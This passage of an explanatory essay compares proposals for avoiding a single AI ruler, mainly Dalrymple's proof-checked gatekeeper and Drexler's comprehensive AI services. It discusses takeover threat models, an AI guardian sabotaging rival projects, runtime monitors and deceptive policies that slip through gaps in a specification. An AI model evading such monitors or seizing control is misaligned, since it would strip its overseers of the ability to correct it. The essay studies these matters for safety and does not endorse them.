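# Four proposals for advanced AI without a single ruler: open agency architecture, comprehensive AI services, ARCHES and defensive acceleration

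## Background: one AI in charge, or many in balance

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services in 2019, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger published ARCHES in 2020, the computer scientist David Dalrymple proposed the open agency architecture in 2022, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration in 2023. All five writers look for ways humanity might live safely with AI systems that match or exceed human ability in most fields, without putting one AI system, or its owner, in charge of everybody else. Their four proposals are very different kinds of document, and at least two of them are not rival blueprints.

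Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out in a short paper on world order and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Singletons, sovereigns and decisive leads

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. It could also be a universally adopted moral code that its followers enforce on one another, provided the code makes the world act as a coordinated whole. This definition is so broad that a treaty among rivals comes close to being a singleton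 if its enforcement is strong enough. The four proposals reject having a single AI, state or group at the top, but not all of them reject binding agreements.

In a multipolar world, several actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. Such a world may come about by itself or because people choose it for safety, according to *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

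A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else, could turn a multipolar world into a singleton. The lead could be short in time. In an example from the book, a project needs a year to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and it reaches strong superintelligence three months later. A project with a six-month head start would therefore finish three months before its closest rival reached the nine-month point.

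There is no clear historical precedent. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant suggested the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after 1945, which the United States chose not to exploit. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived losing a few cities.

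A sovereign AI is a system that acts in the world on its own, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range, whereas a singleton is a kind of world order. Bostrom's book contrasts the sovereign with the oracle, which only answers questions, and the genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next. As *Superintelligence 15* points out, this definition of a sovereign would include an AI that does an office job and causes no trouble. In debates about who rules, the term needs to mean something narrower, an AI system that acts on its own judgement over an open-ended range of matters and that nobody can overrule. Oracles and genies are not obviously safer than sovereigns, because whoever gives the orders controls their power.

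An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The acute risk period is the time when some actor could cause one with AI and nothing reliably prevents it. A guardian could end that period, and in principle so could a treaty or good enough defences.

### Too few hands, or too many

One fear is that somebody takes control of everything, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how this could happen. A project builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and must decide which principles it will follow. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say wherever the principles are unclear or need changing. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board has a huge lead in capability over the rest of the world and, unless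 others check it in time, effectively a decisive strategic advantage. This can lead to rule by the board even if the AI does exactly what its builders intended at every step.

Bostrom explains why a singleton's mistakes would be hard to undo. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its competitors overtake it, its people emigrate, better technology arrives from abroad, and the example of happier neighbours encourages reform. A bad singleton would face none of these outside pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might also suppress every internal challenge and last indefinitely.

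The likelihood of such a takeover depends heavily on how fast AI advances. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion under Grace's notes that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize the world's resources unpunished. He made an exception for very fast jumps in capability, especially those that surprised most of the world. The fear of a single winner is therefore strongest among people who expect abrupt AI progress.

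The opposite fear is that nobody is in charge. Bostrom argues that some coordination problems may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top. His leading example is arms races, which are costly even when they end without a war. He also worries about slow evolutionary pressure, because competition may not favour what people value. *Superintelligence 17* describes an economic version of this worry that involves no violence and no takeover by any agent. If mach substitutes for human workers are cheap, regulation is light and property rights are strong, wages settle near the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a person needs to live. Practically all income then goes to the owners of capital, and people without capital depend on charity or redistribution.

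Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list several such conditions as risks: unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans, and what they call human enfeeblement. Humans could lose control in these ways without a malicious actor or a decisive defeat.

Measures against either danger tend to make the other worse. Merging all advanced AI work into one project would stop the race but create the board that Forethought describes. Spreading the technology widely would prevent a monopoly but increase the number of actors who might do something terrible with it.

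A little arithmetic shows what the choice turns on. Suppose that each advanced AI system has a 90% chance of being trustworthy, independently of the others. A world that installs one of them as its sovereign has a 90% chance of a good ruler. A world with ten has only about a 35% chance that all ten are trustworthy, but a better than 99% chance that at least six are. If a single rogue system can ruin everybody, ten systems are far more dangerous than one. If six sound systems can contain four bad ones, ten are much safer. (Independence is a generous assumption, since systems built by similar methods may well go wrong together.)

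Whether a world of many powers can survive its own failures depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Such a world can survive them if defence is cheap, but when attacking costs little, one hostile or careless actor endangers all the rest.

### The case for a guardian

Some writers have concluded that the world needs a single guardian to get through the acute risk period, when the means of building dangerous AI spread and more and more actors could cause a catastrophe. Persuading nearly all of them to hold back is not enough, because any one of them could still cause it. These writers argue that something must therefore be able to stop every attempt, everywhere, for as long as the danger lasts, and that the guardian should be an AI because human institutions may be too slow or too divided.

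The AI researcher Ben Goertzel coined the name "AI Nanny" for a system along these lines. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested instructing it to leave human development alone except to block existential catastrophes. If somebody were secretly building a dangerous rival, the AI would sabotage the project or contain its product. Such a ruler need not be oppressive. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life because it only enforced a few background conditions. He predicted that intelligent life from Earth would, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton of some kind, but he allowed that the result could be good, bad or neutral.

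The guardian has to be right about what to protect, because nobody can correct it afterwards. Asking it to describe its plans in advance is of limited help. *Superintelligence 15* observes that the future is too large to describe in full, so the system must choose what to mention, and a system that misunderstands human values may leave out the details that would horrify its listeners. The builders are another problem, because until they switch the guardian on, they hold the advantage it is supposed to keep out of everyone's hands.

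An alternative is almost as old as the idea of the singleton. In an October 2007 talk at Stanford, transcribed by a participant in the same reading group, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a large ecology of AI systems and humans under a common constitution. He said people would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, but the AIs could monitor each other, and each would have an interest in stopping the others from breaking the law. He added that thinking on this had barely begun.

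The idea of many AIs in balance attracted less attention than that of a single guardian AI. The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that most scenarios in which AGI arrives soon still end in centralisation, either because governments absorb the leading laboratories or because one system escapes control. Bostrom himself has since suggested, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), that one or more corporations with shareholders in many countries could develop AGI within a framework set by government. This would spread ownership without requiring more than one project.

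### Four other ways

Drexler's report *Reframing superintelligence* was published in 2019 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In it he models how AI develops and argues against picturing advanced AI as one rational mind with goals of its own. He starts from how people actually produce AI systems, which is through research and development made up of tasks that AI can increasingly perform. Progress can then accelerate across many separate tools and teams, without a single machine that rewrites itself. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a growing body of systems that each perform bounded tasks, including developing new services. In this model, agents are one product among others. By the time a strongly self-modifying agent becomes easy to build, the world already has superintelligent-level capabilities and so has less use for one. Drexler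 still expects the new capabilities to bring risks of their own.

ARCHES is a research agenda dated 11 June 2020. Critch and Krueger, then at Berkeley and Montréal, wrote it for AI researchers who already cared about human survival and wanted to know what technical work might help. They describe twenty-nine research directions, note how each might do harm, and decline to rank them. The agenda covers delegation, in which one or more people hand tasks to one or more AI systems, and they question whether solving the case of one person with one system is enough. Their main worry is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the human habitat and that humanity could not stop. They recommend no end state, so a critic can object to their choice of problems but not to a proposed design for society.

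Dalrymple's open agency architecture (OAA), published as an early draft in 2022, is an engineering plan in which an AI may act only after a gatekeeper has seen proof, within an explicit mathematical model of the world, that the action meets an agreed safety specification. Dalrymple would prefer AI systems that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but he doubts that anyone will learn to build them before AGI arrives. His plan is a stopgap that would end the acute risk period and leave that deeper problem for later. It is the closest of the four proposals to the guardian, since he imagines a system that builds protective infrastructure on a planetary scale, though within limits that humans have written down and checked. He has continued the work as Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. He no longer uses OAA as a proper name but still regards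 the newer programme as an open agency architecture.

In a November 2023 essay, Buterin proposed a technology policy called d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. He argues that governments, funders and engineers should speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power, and be warier of those that favour attack or concentrate power. He distrusts plans that protect the world by concentrating control over it, but he also thinks that general hostility to technology would mean giving up enormous benefits. Most of his recommendations can start without a world agreement, although he later added a temporary pause on large-scale computing hardware as a last resort.

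Three of the four proposals have documented links. An open agency divides planning, choosing, acting and auditing into separate roles that are open to inspection, instead of giving them all to one opaque agent. Drexler developed this idea first, and Dalrymple, then his colleague in Oxford, turned it into a specific and much more mathematical design. Dalrymple has said he finds Drexler's arguments against collusion among AI systems convincing, at least for large and carefully designed ensembles. He also drew on work by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant towards a formal account of boundaries, the lines that separate a living thing or a group from its surroundings. Dalrymple hopes that respect for boundaries can provide a safety condition that demands more than "don't kill everyone" and far less than a complete theory of human values.

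Because the proposals differ in kind, they can fail in different ways. CAIS could be wrong about how AI develops, and ARCHES could lead researchers into unproductive work. OAA could prove impossible to build. Buterin's policy could fund all the right defences and still lose to cheaper attacks. Comparing the proposals fairly means asking the same three questions of each, while accepting that some of their authors did not set out to answer all three. What stops one system, or one owner, from taking control? Can defence keep up with attack once both sides have advanced AI? Who must agree with whom to start the arrangement, and to keep it going for as long as it is needed?

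## A gatekeeper that checks AI actions against a formal model

The builders of an airliner or a nuclear plant have to show why it is safe before it may operate, and Dalrymple wants the same rule for advanced AI. At present, AI developers rely mainly on tests in which they put a long list of questions to a model and count the dangerous answers, or ask skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of his research programme, Dalrymple (2024) accepts that such tests can expose a problem. But he thinks a test that exposes none gives little assurance, because users will try prompts and combinations of prompts that no tester thought of.

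*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. The paper would rather see AI safety improve the way bridge building did. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

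Under this plan, people and AI systems write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and the people with a stake in the outcome agree on a specification of what must not happen in it. An AI that nobody needs to trust proposes a way of acting, together with a proof that it meets the specification. A small program checks the proof. While the AI acts, a monitor compares reality with the model and hands control to a simpler backup if the two diverge.

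Dalrymple sketched most of this in his 2022 draft, with a planetary-scale system in mind. The 2024 thesis starts with smaller jobs, such as balancing a power grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has seventeen authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Stephen Omohundro, who in 2007 had imagined AIs under a common constitution. The paper treats the gatekeeper as one of a family of methods that differ in how much they prove and how much they estimate.

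### Writing down the world

A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action. It can be incomplete. A model for running a power grid has to cover generators, lines, weather and demand in as much detail as the specification requires, but it can leave out nearly everything else.

AI systems close to human level would draft the parts of the model from scientific papers, engineering drawings and measurements, and human experts would audit them. Software similar to programmers' version-control systems would record every change and who approved it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Kolly and Segerie wrote and Dalrymple (nicknamed "davidad") proofread, compares the full-sized model proposed in 2022 to a mixture of Google Earth and two video games, with people checking it line by line. The model would be only as detailed as needed. For example, it would include the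 laws of chemistry for a room where a robot runs a chemistry experiment but not for an ordinary room.

The pieces of the model come from fields that use different mathematics, such as differential equations for a generator and random processes for the spread of a disease. Dalrymple's programme therefore began with theory, and its mathematicians are looking for a common language in which modellers can combine the pieces and still read the result.

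Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its own sensors and looser ones of the society around it. The 2024 thesis aimed at levels 2 to 4.

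A model of this size will include many events that nobody can put a probability on, such as a foreign state attacking the grid next winter. An ordinary probabilistic model needs a number for each one anyway, so Dalrymple uses credal sets instead. A credal set is a collection of probability distributions, all of which the modellers regard as admissible, so an event gets a range of probabilities (2% to 10%, say) rather than a single one. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. A policy has to pass under the least favourable distribution in the set.

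*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* represents a world model as a function *m* that takes a state of the world *s* and an action *a*. It returns a set *m*(*s*, *a*) of probability distributions over the next state and over what the AI will then observe. When the set has only one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one.

Credal sets and similar tools also allow the model to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an AGI. They propose instead to list the things a person might do, without predicting which, and to require that the policy be safe for all of them.

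### What must not happen

The specification ψ assigns a value ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model *m*. The value might be the probability that somebody gets hurt. The stakeholders decide which values they can accept. AI systems help them express their wishes in the formal language and look for extreme cases in which the specification is met but people would still be unhappy. When stakeholders disagree, a bargaining procedure chooses among the candidate policies.

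Dalrymple's standard example sets an upper limit on the probability that the AI injures someone who would have stayed unhurt if it had done nothing. The comparison with inaction matters because power grids fail and people fall ill even without AI. Under an absolute limit on blackouts, even those caused by winter storms would count against the controller.

It must also be possible, at least in theory, to satisfy a specification completely, unlike the open-ended reward that developers often use to train an AI. An AI that has met its specification has no reason to push further, as it always would if it were maximising a reward without limit.

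### Proof, check and backup

The AI that searches for a policy can be as clever and opaque as its builders like, but it must deliver a certificate with its answer, which is extra information that lets a much simpler program confirm the answer is right. Similarly, a sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take only a minute to check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people have to understand those lines but not the proof itself. A treacherous or incompetent AI might find no proof or waste people's time, but a correct checker would reject any false proof it produced.

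Finding the proofs is harder. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, which is rapid progress but still far short of the size of a leading AI model. Under the plan in the 2024 thesis, developers would train such a model into a special-purpose network that is easier to prove things about, rather than verify the original model directly.

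The standard of proof has also dropped. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier at least provides a measure of how much it has left uncovered. After public feedback, Dalrymple widened the programme to include level 7. A level 7 verifier would cover every case if it ran for ever, but at any given moment nobody knows how much it has left to cover.

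Once the policy is running, a monitor checks whether incoming data fit the world model, especially the parts the proof depends on. If they don't, a backup policy takes over. It performs less well, but its guarantee holds in a wider range of situations. Switching the AI off instead is often not an option, for example when it is controlling a car on a motorway. The operator can also let the AI run only for a fixed period before it must be verified again. This makes each proof easier because it covers a shorter time.

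### An invented example

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to run a regional network for a week at a time. The stakeholders agree that the controller may raise the chance of a blackout in that week by no more than 1 in 10,000 compared with doing nothing. The controller's developers submit a policy with a certificate. The checker finds the certificate valid, but the certificate shows only that the added risk is between 0.5 and 3 in 10,000. The range is wide because the modellers could not settle how owners of home batteries will react to a sudden jump in prices. The gatekeeper rejects the policy because the upper end of the range exceeds the limit.

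The gatekeeper refuses the policy even though the midpoint, 1.75, is not far above the limit. An ordinary probabilistic model might have let the same policy through. If the modellers had given the mildest reaction a weight of 85% and the worst 15%, the added risk would have been 0.875 in 10,000 (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 3). The decision would then have rested on weights that nobody could defend. With a credal set, the developers have to deal with the uncertainty. They can test the prices on a few thousand households to narrow the range, or look for a policy that keeps more power in reserve.

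So far the example has assumed that the model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for when it may fail. If the chance of failure is at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 168 hourly steps in the week and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the result is about 98.3%. The proof might therefore not apply in up to 1.7% of weeks, which is more than a hundred times the risk the stakeholders were bargaining over. A failure of the model need not cause a blackout, and the monitor may catch it in time. But this figure would fall to the limit only if the model failed in no more than about six hours in ten million.

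### Two hypotheses

In 2022 Dalrymple named the assumptions behind the plan. One is the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive and predictive world model, with credal sets for its uncertainty, that specifies enough of the critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period. A group of humans must also be able to fully understand the model, in the way people understand existing science. Kolly and Segerie call this potentially one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple told them he expects it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

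The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the specification. It holds that there is a set of features, understandable to humans, that describe finite trajectories in such a model, meaning courses of events that end. Each feature takes values from minus infinity up to 0 and can be read as a measure of some violation, with 0 meaning none. According to the hypothesis, if all the features are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable, and holding them at 0 is feasible, with high probability, using scientifically accessible technologies.

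Dalrymple would base these features on boundaries and compares them to a limit on noise. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Such features would cover violence and pandemics, which cross a boundary from outside, but would not authorize the AI to cure cancer, which grows inside one.

Both hypotheses say that something exists, so one failed attempt doesn't refute either. Scientific Sufficiency would be false if every model accurate enough for the task were too large for people to audit or too slow to compute with. It would also be false if every credal set wide enough to contain the truth were so wide that no useful policy could pass the check. A particular set of deontic features is inadequate if humanity could be ruined even while every feature stays near 0. To refute Deontic Sufficiency, someone would have to show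 that every set humans can understand has this flaw, or that no achievable technology can keep all the features of a safe set at 0.

Dalrymple thinks that if either hypothesis fails, people would notice before deployment, and the plan would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. This is convincing when the failure is that the system can't be built, because a team that cannot write the model or find a proof will know it. But if a model passes its audit despite omitting one dangerous mechanism, the team would get no such warning, and the checker would still accept proofs about the model.

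### The model is not the world

This worry is the most common objection to the whole approach, and Dalrymple once raised it himself against similar work by Russell. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that formal verification deduces results from fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of them. Dickson argues that even with such rules, software could hardly get good enough data about the starting conditions to support strong guarantees in the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds applies the point to biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, when the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

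Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, they argue that the most worrying AI systems are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to model. Third, they say that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and building a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

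The argument from the AI's own plans is the weakest of these. An AI might predict the world well with billions of parameters that no human can read, whereas the proposal needs a model that people understand. The gatekeeper's model also has to cover every path to disaster, while an attacker has to foresee only one. Stating the model's uncertainty helps with gaps the modellers know about, but not with mechanisms that have never occurred to them. Unforeseen mechanisms have already caused failures on a small scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself mentions formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

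The two camps disagree less about data than they seem to. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not tell anyone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on the state of human cells. Dalrymple's criteria for a good first application were that the science is already settled and that small initial differences do not greatly change the result. Power grids and supply chains fit that description. Success there would have shown that the gatekeeper can work where Dickson's objection is weakest, but not whether anyone could model a whole society or a biosphere.

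### Where the hard part goes

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, had made a different complaint about Drexler's services. He expected that if the work were divided among narrow systems, either none of them would be intelligent enough for the job, or one would be so intelligent that the whole alignment problem would reappear inside it. Dalrymple considered this objection to his own plan and largely accepted the description. He answered that the component with "enough AGI" is the one that searches for policies, and that formal specifications and proofs keep it aimed at the right objective. If the hard problem means building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever, he was content to bypass it for now.

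Another commenter on the draft thought the danger starts earlier, when the system that builds the world model has to acquire understanding that humans lack. Dalrymple expected the modelling to consist mostly of consolidating known science. He said that much-faster-than-human ingenuity comes in later, with the engineering.

The proof requirement deals with a large part of Soares's worry. A policy that breaks the specification within the model has no valid proof, whether the cause is hidden goals, bad training or a plain mistake. The specification and the model are still weak points, because an optimiser strong enough to design the policy is also strong enough to find one that satisfies the theorem through a gap that human readers missed.

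Credal sets are supposed to close such gaps. For every deceptive policy, at least one distribution in the set should expose the trick, so that the policy fails in the worst case. The set must therefore be wide enough to catch every trick but narrow enough to let honest policies through. One commenter said that the plan depends heavily on this balance and that a toy example should be able to demonstrate it if it is achievable. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and had such a demonstration on his to-do list.

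About two years later, a co-author of the explanation reviewed Kolly and Segerie's roadmap and found that nobody had built the toy version it called for, a simple video game that used credal sets to represent uncertainty. The lack of prototypes was this reviewer's main reason for not recommending such research to policymakers. A more sceptical reviewer could not see how anyone would prove that even a robot factory was safe, which seemed the least a useful system should be able to do. Soares's assessment, quoted in the explanation, is milder than his earlier complaint. He doubted that the technical hopes would work out, but thought it rare for anyone to have such hopes and also "a plan that is maybe feasible if they do".

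### What counts as harm

Unlike a blackout, most of the things people care about are hard to define. To forbid a chatbot to give harmful advice, a specification would have to define which advice is harmful, and that depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Developers usually fall back on a measurable proxy that tends to accompany harm. Such proxies often stop working once a capable system optimises against them, a tendency economists call Goodhart's law.

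Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition of harm. Every outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, the utility one would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some other event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a grid controller cuts off one street to save the rest of a city, when it could have spared that street and cut off another. The street's residents have suffered harm if the default is a normal evening, but not if it is the city-wide blackout that was about to happen. The mathematics is the same with either default, so somebody has to choose one. The paper describes applying the definition to a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

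They reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to this one. AI could also help write the specification, for instance by producing cases where two drafts conflict. In 2022 Dalrymple argued that the specification only has to rule out the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, much as laws have reduced violence and theft by drawing increasingly definite lines. This is a fair answer for a stopgap that lasts a few weeks, and according to Kolly and Segerie, that is the period he is optimistic about. They consider it risky to rely on such a partial specification for decades.

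### The programme changes course

ARIA backed the plan with £59m, according to its public *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The programme had three strands. Mathematicians and software developers would build the modelling language and the proof checker, a single institution with strict security would develop the machine learning, and other teams would test the gatekeeper in real industries. The machine-learning strand needed the security because a method for building AI that provably obeys any specification would work equally well with a bad one.

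Dalrymple dropped the machine-learning strand in November 2025, just before choosing who would receive its £18m. He explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous twelve months, every leading model had been more capable than he had expected by then. He now thought most of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, and he had told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, they stopped, and the money went to the tools instead.

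ARIA then cancelled the second round of industrial trials, which would have put AI in charge of physical systems under quantitative guarantees. It explained that progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civil and harmful uses might not become openly available. This is a basic problem for the original idea, because a gatekeeper protects people from the AI systems that run behind it and offers much less protection when anybody can get a dangerous model without one.

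By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become its technical adviser. In that month's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The 2024 thesis had counted on such a consensus to keep rivals from racing ahead with unchecked systems. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. It will use them first in cybersecurity, where an American research programme has already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers.

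As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections increasingly run over the open internet. ARIA has since invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate partner attacks the software they produce.

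This keeps much of the 2022 design, including the certificates, the small trusted checker and the use of AI whose output nobody has to take on trust. The world model is smaller. For a firewall, it consists mainly of the meaning of a programming language, the behaviour of a chip and a list of what an attacker can do. People have designed or can write down nearly all of this, which makes success more likely, but a verified firewall would provide little evidence for Scientific or Deontic Sufficiency.

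Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices before the programme ends in 2027. One of her open questions is whether the leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The checker can reject a bad proof from an AI that is working against its users, but she writes that how much useful work the programme gets out of such an AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

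## Bounded services instead of one general agent

The gatekeeper plan leaves the hard thinking to an opaque AI and relies on proofs to keep the results safe. Drexler also expects opaque systems to do most of the thinking, but he seeks safety in how people divide the work among them. He argues that if each system does a limited job and others check it, nobody needs to build a single machine that plans and acts in every field.

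### What makes a task a service

In *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A typical service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, the task "Translate this contract into Polish by noon, using one server" has all three limits, while "Keep our company ahead of its rivals" has none of them.

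Limiting a task to one subject does not limit the resources a system might use for it. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in conversation that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom later argued more generally that a system can usually further its final goal, whatever that is, by staying in existence, protecting its goals from change, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts this for goals that reach far into the future. But surviving into next week would not help a program whose whole task is to translate one sentence, however intelligent the program is. If its developers also penalize computing time, training should eliminate any effort it spends on other things.

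Either a tool or an agent can provide a service. A tool returns an answer and leaves the user to act on it. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler said he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed towards goals, makes plans and interacts with the world, though he admitted the line is not sharp. By this test a self-driving car is an agent, and the service it provides is a journey. A translation program is a tool, because it only turns one string of characters into another. Knowing all of history and chemistry would improve its translations, but it would still be a tool. Drexler thinks the world can do without a general agent, which is a single system that can learn and perform practically any task and pursues long-range goals of its own.

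He also distinguishes the ability to learn from the ability to solve problems, which people tend to combine under the word "intelligence". We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving problems well. The two abilities are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them when they train a model and then release a fixed version of it. A highly skilled system therefore does not have to change while it works. Developers can collect the experience of thousands of copies, train a new version centrally and test it before anyone uses it.

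### From automated research to general capability

Drexler's main argument assumes, as most people worried about superintelligence do, that progress in AI will let machines take over all human tasks, piece by piece. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so machines can take over AI research as well, and each part they take over speeds up work on the rest. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject the assumption.

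Drexler then breaks AI research down into its tasks. Researchers invent training methods, build benchmarks, search for better network designs, design chips, consult users and test products. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires competence in everything. By 2018 automated systems were already designing some neural networks better than human experts could. In his talk, Drexler said a senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns, would require human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper in which a machine chose them better than people did.

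Once enough of this work runs automatically, the systems together can provide the service of developing new services. If a port authority wants software to schedule its cranes, one system interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Others propose designs, train and test the software, monitor its performance and prepare the next version. Together the systems could do this for almost any request, even if no single one could. Drexler regards this collective ability as general intelligence, writing that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

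A general agent is then optional. Drexler thinks people would have very little reason to build one, since services that are easier to test and control could already do whatever it might do for them.

Human oversight need not slow this process down much. Drexler argues that human participation in research can cause delays, but that people can set the research objectives and watch for signs of danger from outside the loop in which machines improve basic algorithms. He expects people to be much more closely involved in developing applications, because a product developed without consulting its users is unlikely to be what they want.

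Drexler makes a good case that a general agent is unnecessary. Whether people will build one anyway depends on costs, competition and ambition, which his premises barely cover. He acknowledges this, presenting CAIS partly as a description of how developers already work and partly as advice to continue. He also lists ways it could go wrong, including that powerful services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

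### Why a tool might become an agent

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tools are under economic pressure to become agents. A tool has to wait for somebody to act on its answer. Say a program needs ten seconds to work out what a warehouse should reorder, and a manager needs five minutes to approve the list. A competitor who skips approval can make 31 decisions in the time this warehouse needs for one, and the competitor's advantage grows as software gets faster. Gwern adds that an agent can optimise things a tool cannot, including its own thinking.

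Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of Drexler's report, answered the second point by arguing that separate services would work on improving how AI systems think, so a unified agent would have no special advantage at that task. Shah also stressed that Drexler objects only to a monolithic agent that can learn any task and optimises a long-term goal. Services can still act in the world, and many of them will be agents.

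Shah was less sure that services could cover everything. One reader asked how a service would predict the disruption caused by a new technology, with so little past data to train it on. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but the reader thought that a world with such a reasoner would no longer fit the CAIS model. Shah replied that he couldn't explain how to build such services. He was relying on the broad trend of AI taking on increasingly complex tasks in particular fields.

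Drexler answers the economic point by separating tactics from strategy. In a battle or a financial market, speed can justify leaving tactical decisions to a machine. Strategic decisions take longer and matter more, and people can compare the options an AI offers before they choose. Those in charge also tend to want to keep their power. This argument is plausible for generals and chief executives. It is weaker for warehouse managers, whose employers may want to save their salaries, and decisions at that level add up to much of what happens in an economy.

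The AI researcher Richard Ngo published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after discussing the model with Drexler several times. Ngo broadly agreed that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single system did. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services might converge into something that behaves like one goal-directed agent. He also thought CAIS might be a poor guide to the later period when AI becomes truly dangerous, even if it described the early stage well.

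Drexler does expect some convergence, in that an economy of services as a whole will tend to protect itself, improve its technology and acquire resources, because firms and programs that do these things flourish. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, and says they no more amount to a will than the tendencies of today's global economy do. This answers the claim that a scheming mind must emerge, but it answers Ngo's worry about danger less well, since competition can ruin people without anyone intending it.

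Drexler has answered the complaint that CAIS "dramatically underrates the importance of general intelligence" by saying that it is a way of thinking about how to implement general intelligence, not a substitute for it. He does not claim that CAIS solves the alignment problem. When critics ask which part of his scheme solves the hard problem, he says the question is mistaken, because engineers usually solve problems by improving many components and combining them.

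### The open agency

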